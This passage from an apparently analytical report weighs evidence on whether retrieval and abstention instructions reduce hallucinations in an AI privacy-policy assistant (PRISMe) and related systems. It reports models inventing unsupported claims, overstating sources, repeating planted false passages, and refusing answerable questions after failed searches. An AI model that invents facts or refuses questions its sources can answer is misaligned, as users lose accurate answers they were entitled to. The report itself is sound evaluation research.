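The researchers left out 29 of the 368 original questions because these referred to earlier parts of a conversation. This simplified the replay but also removed questions that may be difficult for retrieval. The researchers asked the new version the other 339 questions and checked every reply by hand.

The system abstained on 143 questions. Freiberger and colleagues give these reasons:

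| Reason for abstaining | Questions | Share of 339 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The question asked for information outside the policy | 45 | 13.3% |
| The policy was vague or only implied an answer | 42 | 12.4% |
| PRISMe had copied only part of the policy | 13 | 3.8% |
| The search missed the text, or the question needed the whole policy | 43 | 12.7% |
| Total | 143 | 42.2% |

They considered the first 45 abstentions right and the next 42 acceptable. A typical question in the second group was how a company ensures that it collects only necessary data, when the policy described no specific process. Abstaining avoids inventing one. But the model could also have replied faithfully that the policy makes this promise without explaining how the company keeps it, which would have been more useful to someone judging the policy.

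Of the 196 answers, 185 were correct and fully faithful to the policy, and 11 had problems. The next table compares these problems with those in the original answers, as percentages of the 196 new answers and the 368 original ones.

| Problem | Original | Replay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Partly copied policy | 13 (3.5%) | 0 |
| Missing page context | 4 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Euphemistic wording | 12 (3.3%) | 0 |
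| Omitted information | 12 (3.3%) | 5 (2.6%) |
| Generic answer | 8 (2.2%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Hallucination | 5 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Misunderstood question | 4 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Mixed signals | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Wrong conclusion from the correct passage | 0 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Total | 60 (16.3%) | 11 (5.6%) |

Omissions fell by more than half, but the new version also gave far fewer answers, so the rate per answer fell only from 3.3% to 2.6%. The five remaining omissions occurred because the search did not return every user right or third party in the policy.

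The improvement in wording is more convincing. Euphemistic answers fell from 12 to none, and the researchers judged 40 of the new answers noticeably more precise and practical than the originals. Some explained specific clauses where the originals had given general advice about data sharing.

### Were the hallucinations eliminated?

According to the paper's introduction, the replay "showed that hallucinations were eliminated". The researchers counted none in the replay, but the evidence for a lasting change is weaker. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is above the original rate of 1.36%.

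The 196 answers also exclude the questions that had originally led to hallucinations. Freiberger and colleagues report that on each of these questions, the new version said that the policy did not contain enough information. It therefore abstained on all of them and answered none correctly. For the 196 questions it did answer, the researchers had found no hallucinations in the original answers either.

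The measured improvement therefore came entirely from abstaining. A model with a lower rate of this kind doesn't necessarily know more. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained more often, so its hallucination rate was lower, at 30.0% compared with Gemma's 58.7%.

PRISMe's abstentions were at least well targeted. The new version declined 42% of the questions, including all five of the earlier failures. If it had declined the same share at random, it would have included all five only about 1% of the time.

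A sign test can compare the two versions on the same questions. It ignores questions with the same result both times and counts the changes in each direction. If all five hallucinations were in the replay, five questions improved and none became worse. If the versions were equally prone to hallucinate, the probability that all five changes would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper does not list the 29 questions it left out of the replay. If one of the five hallucinations came from those questions, only four questions improved, and the probability rises to 0.125.

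The result also depends on whether the one wrong conclusion from a correct passage counts as a hallucination. The researchers did not count it. However, their 2025 paper on explainable AI in privacy and security (Freiberger et al.) uses a definition from earlier research that includes output unfaithful to the source provided, and a false inference from a policy fits that definition.

If it counts, the Wilson interval for the replay's rate is 0.1% to 2.8%. If the original answer to the same question was sound, the sign test then has five improvements and one deterioration, and its p-value rises to 0.22.

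The paper reports its hallucination count only for the 196 answers, so the count excludes any general remarks that accompanied an abstention. For example, a reply that declines to name a company's trusted partners could still make a false general claim about what such partners do. The replay changed only the chat, so it also provides no evidence about errors in PRISMe's ratings of policies.

The stock reply was also false or misleading about the policy in the 43 cases where the policy could have supported an answer. The developers wrote that reply, so these errors don't reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. But under the factual rule, an evaluator who labelled abstentions as well as answers could count up to 43 false replies, or 12.7% of the questions.

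### More than one change at once

Retrieval usually gives a model a document that it would otherwise lack. But the original PRISMe already had the whole policy in its prompt, or as much of it as the software had copied, so retrieval could only select parts of that text.

At the same time, the researchers told the model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it a sentence for abstaining. The published prompts show other differences as well:

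| | Original chat | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Everything PRISMe had copied | At most four chunks |
| Limit on sources | None | Answer only from the supplied text |
| Instruction to abstain | None | A stock reply, with optional general remarks |
| PRISMe's rating of the criterion | Included in the criterion chats | Not in the printed prompt |
| Model writing the answers | GPT-4o | Not named |

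The paper names the embedding model, but neither the paper nor the appendix names the model that wrote the replay's answers. It was probably GPT-4o, which wrote the original chat answers. If it was a different model, the change of model could also explain some of the improvement.

The instruction to act as an experienced expert may have encouraged the original story about the worst privacy policy. The replay's prompt kept that instruction and the new version still abstained, so the other changes were enough to overcome any effect it had.

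The instruction probably accounts for much of the drop in hallucinations. They came from questions the policy did not answer, and selecting passages from a policy cannot supply a missing fact. Dewri's test with the IEEE policy also supports this, because a stricter question stopped GPT-4o from inventing information even though the document in the prompt was the same.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested such an instruction, which told GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The model received the same 50 questions with and without the instruction, and each question came with the same supporting text, or none, both times. The hallucination rate was 30% without the instruction and zero with it, but the instructed model also refused one of the ten questions it should have answered.

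Hintsanen then gave GPT-4o 100 questions with no supporting text. The model answered all of them without the instruction and abstained on all of them with it, so removing the text was not enough to make it abstain.

These figures do not predict PRISMe's rate. Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, even if the answer was true. Some questions came with contradictory sources or pressure to answer confidently. Noticing that a fact is missing may also be harder in a 31,000-word policy than in a short passage.

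Retrieval could have helped PRISMe in part by making it easier to notice when a policy lacks the requested fact. A model can check four chunks for a missing fact more easily than a long policy, and an empty search is an explicit signal to abstain. The replay cannot show how much either effect contributed.

### The missing control

To separate the effects, the researchers would need to give the model the whole policy together with the replay's instructions. A full comparison has four versions:

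| | Original instructions | Instructions to use only the text and abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | Original study: 5 hallucinations in 368 answers | Not tested |
| Retrieved chunks | Not tested | Replay: none in 196 answers, with 143 abstentions |

The top-right version matters most to a developer. If it abstained on the five troublesome questions and also answered most of the 43 that retrieval lost, PRISMe would not need retrieval to prevent these hallucinations. If it still invented answers, the smaller selection of text probably helps prevent them when retrieval is used. The bottom-left version would show what retrieval does without the new instructions.

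*PolicyGuard* (2026) compares using the whole text with using selected passages, though for the different task of checking confidentiality agreements against an organisation's rules. The best retrieval method scored 42.5 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms. Prompts with the whole contract scored between 42.2 and 42.9, so selecting passages brought no clear gain.

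The control for PRISMe should use the same saved policies, the same named model, and the same wording for the reply to an unanswerable question. The researchers should also rerun the original version, because it might not repeat all five hallucinations even if nothing had changed. Running each version several times would show which errors persist.

Most of the 339 questions would add little to a comparison of hallucination rates. If all five hallucinations came from the 45 questions that the policy doesn't answer, the original rate on those questions was about 11%. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test would need about 115 such questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 11% to 2%. It would also need answerable questions, to show whether a version avoids errors only by refusing too many questions.

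The researchers can use a model other than GPT-4o for the comparison, as long as they run all four versions on the same model. Results from a current model would be more useful to developers now.

A later study does not fill the gap. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) built a privacy assistant for a virtual-reality app store and tested it with 21 people. They cite the PRISMe replay among the evidence that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but their own assistant gave GPT-4o the whole policy without instructing it to abstain, and they did not check whether its answers were accurate.

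### What the abstentions cost

The new version answered 196 of the 339 questions, so its coverage was 58%. That figure makes the loss look larger than it was, because some questions had no answer in the policy. Coverage rises as the calculation leaves out questions that the system had reason to decline:

| Questions included | Answered | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions in the replay | 196 of 339 | 58% |
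| Without the 45 outside the policy | 196 of 294 | 67% |
| Also without the 42 with vague or implied answers | 196 of 252 | 78% |
| Also without the 13 affected by partial copying | 196 of 239 | 82% |

The last row comes closest to measuring the loss caused by retrieval. The copied policy contained enough information to answer 239 questions, but the new version failed to answer 43 of them, or 18%. The paper does not separate failed searches from questions that needed the whole policy, so it is unclear how many of the 43 the new version could have answered with a better search.

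These unnecessary abstentions also change the comparison of total problems. The original count of 60 included 13 incomplete replies caused by partial copying. If we add the replay's incomplete replies of this kind and the 43 lost answers to its 11 problems, the total is 67 in 339, or 19.8%, compared with 16.3% originally. By this measure, the new version did not fail less often, though a refusal often does less harm than a false answer.

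If the original answers to the 43 lost questions had problems at the overall rate of 16.3%, about 36 of them were sound. The new version therefore lost roughly seven good answers for each of the five hallucinations it removed. A developer who cared only about those two outcomes would prefer the new version if a hallucination were more than about seven times as bad as a missing answer, which may well be true for legal or medical data. The more specific answers and the end of euphemistic wording also count in the new version's favour.

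The abstentions also removed general advice, a loss that coverage does not measure. Participants had liked this advice in the original PRISMe. When Freiberger and colleagues restricted the model to the policy in a first, strict run of the replay, both the contradictory answers and the useful explanations disappeared.

The researchers then allowed general remarks and ran all the questions again, which produced the results above. This restored some of the advice, now clearly separated from statements based on the policy. It also brought back two answers in which the general remarks conflicted with the policy-based part. The paper gives no count of the useful answers that the remarks restored.

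Freiberger and colleagues expect the effects to vary between users. Someone checking a business partner's policy may prefer a strict system that reports only what the text supports. People with little knowledge often need a term or practice explained before they can ask a precise question, and they might stop exploring after repeated refusals.

The researchers suggest bypassing retrieval for questions that need the whole policy. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has a model choose between retrieval and the full document before it answers. Its prompt recommends the full document if the text fits in the model's context window and the question requires combining information from several sections. Every policy in the PRISMe study would have fitted. A model could therefore read the full policy to list all the third parties that receive a user's data, and use retrieval to answer a question about one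 retention period.

Speed was not a strong reason to avoid the full text either. In a test after the study, the original chat averaged 1.9 seconds for short answers and 8.3 seconds for long ones, and participants generally found it responsive. Sending a whole policy with every question costs more, but an operator can weigh that cost against the answers that retrieval would miss.

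## Where retrieval helps and where it does not: evidence from other systems

The PRISMe replay changed the text and the instructions together, so it does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Other researchers have varied the two separately, mostly with questions about subjects other than privacy. In their tests, retrieval helped most when a document contained a fact the model lacked. It helped much less, and sometimes did harm, when the retrieved text was incomplete or wrong.

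### When a document supplies the missing fact

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without web search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had instructions to cite a source for each factual claim.

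For every subject except programming, a judge model took up to five claims from each answer, looked up the cited sources and read their full text, including PDFs. It labelled a claim a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim. For programming, it labelled the whole answer a hallucination if any package, function or installation command in it was invented.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
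|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Each run covered at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming answers, so chance could easily explain both rises.

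Most of the remaining errors were claims that cited a real source but went beyond its content. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias. This difference probably explains part of the gap between them.

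Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answers reappeared later in the conversation.

An assistant for web services could fail in the same way by linking to Larkmoor's real refund page and stating a deadline that is not on it. The working link makes the answer look checked. Evaluators therefore have to look for the supporting sentence on the page. A test that only confirms that links open would miss most of the errors that remained in this study.

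The rates cannot be applied to web services, because the researchers chose hard questions and both models now have successors. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to small companies. It used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. The refund terms of a small shop are likely to be obscure in this sense, so an assistant has good reason to search for them rather than answer from memory.

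Even outside knowledge corrects only some errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the methods that supply it corrected about 20% of confabulations, a smaller share than for errors that rewording alone could fix, although missing knowledge should matter most for confabulations. The paper attributes this to added text often lacking the particular fact the model needs. It recommends trying other wordings before adding documents. That advice is less useful for a question about a shop's retention period, because rewording can't produce a fact the model never learned.

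Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, tested retrieval on policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rather than from web services. They asked ten questions of Mistral 7B, an old, small model. The faithfulness of its answers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.35 without retrieval and 0.62 with it. On a question about reporting infectious diseases, the search returned irrelevant text, and the score fell from 0.40 without retrieval to zero with it.

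The paper reports that re-ranking, in which a second model compares the question with each of ten candidate passages and keeps the best three, raised that score to an average of 0.80. However, its ten published scores with re-ranking average 0.70, and three of the ten questions did worse than without it. With so few questions, the study supports the general direction of the effect but not its size.

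### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

A similarity search returns the closest passages, whether or not they contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, studied what models do with such passages. They called a text sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. So a policy that promises deletion after "the statutory period" without naming a country is insufficient for "When will you delete my data?" They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the texts after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

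Models abstained less often when they were given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because some of the passages contained the answer. But when the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, the models generally gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

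They also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Some of these answers came from the model's training, and others were lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does this site sell my data?" is therefore weak evidence that the assistant found the relevant clause.

Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining whenever the text is insufficient, because that would also discard correct answers. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence and abstained when the resulting score was low. Among the answers the model still gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%. But if an assistant promises to report only what a policy contains, a correct guess is still unfaithful, and it makes more sense to abstain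 whenever the text is insufficient.

Those models are from 2024. Three studies from 2026 gave models an explicit instruction to abstain, and their results differ widely.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 without. Each model still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient text. Phi-4 did best, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered from the text. Larger models did not always do better. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters answered 40.7% of the questions with insufficient text, and the one with 32 billion answered 48.7%.

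Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got nearly the opposite result with three small models. When none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer, models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the questions.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. A student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and point out any gap cut these rates to 0% and 6%. It also led Llama to withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

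The studies probably disagree in large part because some used text that came closer to answering the question. Chen and colleagues created text that nearly answered it, for example by replacing one of two necessary passages with a related one. The remaining text might name a film's director and mention an award the film won, but not give the director's year of birth. Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer, and Mohammadi wrote questions whose parts depended on clearly separate facts. The studies also used different models and formats. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have affected how often they abstained.

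A policy that mentions "trusted partners" without naming them is a near miss for a question about who they are, so the less favourable result may be the better guide to such questions. Larkmoor should include some of these questions in its own test, along with questions on subjects its policy never mentions.

An operator can also check whether the text is sufficient before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built a small scoring program that tests whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any of them offers an answer. A small language model then reads the passages together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, the program ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same task. An assistant could search again or abstain when the score is low, although at this error rate it would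 still miss many cases where the text is insufficient.

### When a failed search causes a refusal

Retrieval can also prevent a model from answering questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, compared three models with and without five retrieved abstracts. All three did worse with the abstracts. Two of them declined to answer when the search missed the relevant document, whereas without any retrieved text they attempted an answer and were sometimes right. The third, gpt-oss-20b, stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

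Losing an answer that the model would have given from memory matters less for questions about web services. A model may remember a large company's refund period correctly, but neither the user nor the operator can tell from the answer whether the company has since changed it. A refusal that links to the company's refund page may well be more useful.

Needless refusals are avoidable. *The RAT* (2026), which fitted a statistical model to results from 27 retrieval set-ups, found that models seldom abstained after a successful search and did so much more often after a failed one. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models differed widely in how often they abstained despite having enough information, and that small models did so more often. It also found that models often invented an answer when a question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to cover it. Many privacy questions are like this,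 since most people could give a plausible account of what a shop does with an email address.

Labelling errors can distort all these measurements. A common shortcut is to mark one passage as the source of each answer, then treat a question as unanswerable if the search does not return that passage. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found that 28% to 72% of the search results without the marked passage still contained the answer, often in a neighbouring passage. The share was highest for the best search method, so the shortcut penalised good systems most. A retention period may likewise appear in both the privacy policy and the help pages. Evaluators should read the text the model received before they label an answer unsupported.

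### When the model has the answer and misstates it

Mohammadi's added sentence stopped nearly all the invented answers but not the overstatements. In a scenario about automated job applications, the reference material stated that many job sites prohibit bots. A model asked about the sites' terms of use answered with a flat "no", which would mislead someone using a site that allows bots. In another case, a model changed "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" to a need for explicit consent. Dewri found the same kind of error in answers about the IEEE's privacy policy.

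These errors are hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, found an added or strengthened claim in only 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found one in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi, the only human labeller, then labelled 30 parts and agreed with the two judges only moderately (kappa of 0.52 and 0.61). Most disagreements were about whether an answer had strengthened the text. With so small a human check, the exact rates are uncertain, but an assistant that scores well on unanswerable questions could clearly still overstate its source in a noticeable share of answerable ones.

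The best-known test of such errors in commercial products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 200 legal questions to three tools that search legal databases before answering. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which makes two of the tools, had said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

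The three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison, but still did so on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less often than Westlaw's tool but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

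Some of the errors show why retrieving a relevant document is not enough. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The old ruling closely matches the question in wording and subject, and is the wrong source only because it was later overturned. Magesh and colleagues also note that the applicable rule depends on place and on special conditions that similarity of wording does not capture. Privacy policies pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because they have sections for particular regions and old versions that read almost like the current one.

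These figures describe the products as they were before the article appeared in 2025. Fan and colleagues later reused the questions, which make up 200 of the 250 legal questions in their benchmark. With web search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's claims about legal cases and 35.6% of GPT-5.2's were hallucinations. The two studies' rates are not comparable, because the earlier ones are shares of answers and the later ones are shares of claims, and the later models searched the open web instead of a legal database. But the newer result shows that this kind of question remained difficult for strong models with search.

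### Retrieval or the whole document

If the whole document fits in the prompt, the developer can include all of it and avoid search errors. Banerjee and colleagues compared this approach with retrieval, using questions about scientific papers. Each question came with 11 papers and identified the right one by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The model received either all 11 papers or the three paragraphs from them that best matched the question. The table shows the average score for the 38 answerable questions, where 1 is perfect, and uses the better of two retrieval formats for each model.

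| Model | All 11 papers | Retrieved paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 0.12 |

Full reading did better for all five models, but only by two to five questions per model, and all the models answered the same 38 questions. Full reading also did better in a larger test with 200 questions and three open-weight models, by 0.07 to 0.24 on the answerable questions.

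Retrieval also caused more refusals. The models declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given retrieved paragraphs and 13% to 18% when given the full papers. Twelve of the 50 questions were unanswerable, and the extra refusals earned points on those, so the two methods had almost equal combined scores. Publishing only the combined score would have hidden the difference on the answerable questions.

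Banerjee and colleagues attribute much of the loss to splitting the papers into paragraphs, because it may be unclear which paper a paragraph comes from when it is read alone. Adding the papers' titles and abstracts to the retrieved paragraphs, and marking where text between them was missing, improved the scores of four of the five models. A developer who needs retrieval for a set of policies can similarly attach the company's name, the date, the region and the section heading to every chunk.

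A system may not be able to read all of a large collection to find the right documents. Banerjee and colleagues also tested questions that needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. Ten retrieved chunks included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those chunks. It answered 86% correctly when it was given all the necessary articles plus 20 others, but the researchers had then already done the hardest part of the search. The 26-point gap therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the articles, and does not estimate how much full reading would improve accuracy in practice.

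Full reading also has weaknesses, especially in older models. Banerjee and colleagues gave models texts with two relevant lines and asked them to cite every line they had used. GPT-4o, the model behind the original PRISMe, cited the main line 71.3% of the time and the supporting line 20.9%. GPT-5 cited the main line 95.1% of the time and the supporting line 98.6%. If a policy states a rule in one section and an exception in another, GPT-4o would be much more likely than GPT-5 to leave one of them uncited.

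One comparison of finished products appears to favour retrieval. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three tools five questions, from broad to very specific, about the legal battle over TikTok in the United States. They supplied each tool with 10, 100 or 300 documents on the subject. Hallucinations appeared in 13% of answers from NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them, compared with 40% of those from ChatGPT and 40% of those from Gemini.

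The paper tested only 40 answers, and NotebookLM's 13% is 2 out of 15, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 38%. If the tools were equally reliable, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 2 in 15 against 10 in 25 about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A single author labelled every answer. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the other two tools gave 10 answers and which gave 15, though the published rate for both is 40%.

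Even a larger sample would not have isolated the effect of retrieval, because ChatGPT also retrieved passages in this test while Gemini read everything. Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM's citations helped, but the products differ in many other ways. The study's description of the errors is more useful. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or repeated someone's opinion as fact. Both kinds of error occurred with and without retrieval.

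### Tests on privacy policies

Researchers studying privacy policies have mostly asked models to extract information, a narrower task than answering users' questions. *Beyond GDPR* (2026) used software to check 429,049 extracted passages against the source policies of mobile augmented-reality apps. The software accepted exact copies and compared the meaning of other passages with the source text. Both of the paper's measures were above 98%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) gave models ten policies and also found that nearly all the output came from the supplied text. The researchers checked the exceptions by hand, traced them to shortened sentences, and found no hallucinations.

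In *LADFA*, Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues (2026) used retrieval to map which data ten car apps collect, who receives it and why. The system searched a knowledge base that the team had compiled from earlier studies to help the model interpret the apps' policies. Three of the authors rated the results, and the average was between 6 and 7 out of 7 for most tasks. These ratings cannot show how much retrieval contributed, because there was no version without the knowledge base for comparison.

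These results suggest that models can copy and sort what a policy contains very reliably. That agrees with the PRISMe study, where the hallucinations came from questions the policy did not answer. But models have little opportunity to fill gaps when they only have to report what is in the text, so the high scores do not predict how an assistant will handle a customer who asks about something the policy does not cover. In Mohammadi's job-site scenario, by contrast, Haiku made unsupported claims about 97% of the uncovered parts without the added sentence, the highest share in any of the five scenarios.

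### When the source is wrong or out of date

Everything so far assumes that the retrieved text is correct. Setiawan also tested incorrect text by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage about a singer kept all its other details but had another person's name. The models received the altered passage with four others that did not contain an answer.

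The instruction that had almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing now failed. The models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, so the models passed on the error for about one question in four. Only 3% of the answers were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step before deciding made little difference.

This is expected, because the instruction is to check whether the text contains an answer, and it does. The models that repeated the planted name followed the faithfulness rule, and so did the assistant that relied on Larkmoor's old policy. A test that checks answers only against the retrieved text will therefore count the assistant's answer as a success.

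Setiawan compared the model's answer from the text with its answer from memory and had it abstain when they differed. This cut the share of questions answered to 13.3% and discarded many correct answers. Another version checked whether any passage contradicted the model's memory. It kept more correct answers but failed when the memory matched the false passage. Such a match is likely with an outdated policy, because the model may have learned the old version in training. An operator can avoid the problem more directly by fetching the current policy and recording its date.

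A model can also make the opposite error and follow its general knowledge instead of a correct but unusual text. Banerjee and colleagues gave models a line that conflicted with common knowledge and asked for an answer based on the text alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still mostly followed the text, though they cited the right lines less often. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Claude Sonnet models did much worse than when the line agreed with common knowledge. If most shops allow 30 days for returns and Larkmoor allows 10, an older model may answer 30 even with Larkmoor's terms in its prompt.

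Neither experiment used two company documents that contradict each other, a problem Xian and colleagues found at many US banks. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of the texts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, so an assistant with live search will often encounter such conflicts. Both experiments also used artificial errors, and Setiawan's models had at most 8 billion parameters. Stronger models may notice more contradictions, but they cannot tell that a coherent policy is out of date unless the prompt indicates its date.

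Hagar and colleagues found that an answer could present a senator's opinion from a document as fact. An assistant could do the same with promotional text, such as a company's description of its own "industry-leading" security. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

### The evidence by condition

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact and a document contains it | Retrieval usually reduces hallucinations, but many claims still go beyond the cited source | Moderate: Fan and colleagues tested the same models with and without search, on hard questions from other fields |
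| The text lacks the answer, and the model has no instruction to abstain | Models often answer anyway, and retrieved text can make them abstain less | Moderate: two studies agree, one of old models and one small pilot |
| The text lacks the answer, and the model has an instruction to abstain | Few invented answers when the gap is clear, many when the text comes close | Moderate: the studies conflict, and most of the models were small |
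| The search misses the relevant text | More refusals, including of questions the model could have answered | Moderate: the size of the effect varies greatly between models |
| The text contains the answer, but the model overstates or misreads it | Retrieval does not prevent the error | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often |
| The whole document fits in the prompt | Full reading does somewhat better and causes fewer refusals | Moderate: Banerjee and colleagues used scientific papers, with only 38 answerable questions for the strongest models |
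| A document tool retrieves passages and cites them | Possibly fewer hallucinations | Weak: 40 answers, and the tools differ in other ways |
| The task is to extract what a privacy policy contains | Output closely matches the policy | Moderate for extraction, but no evidence on what retrieval adds |
| The source is false or outdated | Models often repeat the error | Moderate for small models and planted errors, untested on real outdated policies |
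| The source is promotional | Unknown | None beyond a few examples of opinions restated as facts |
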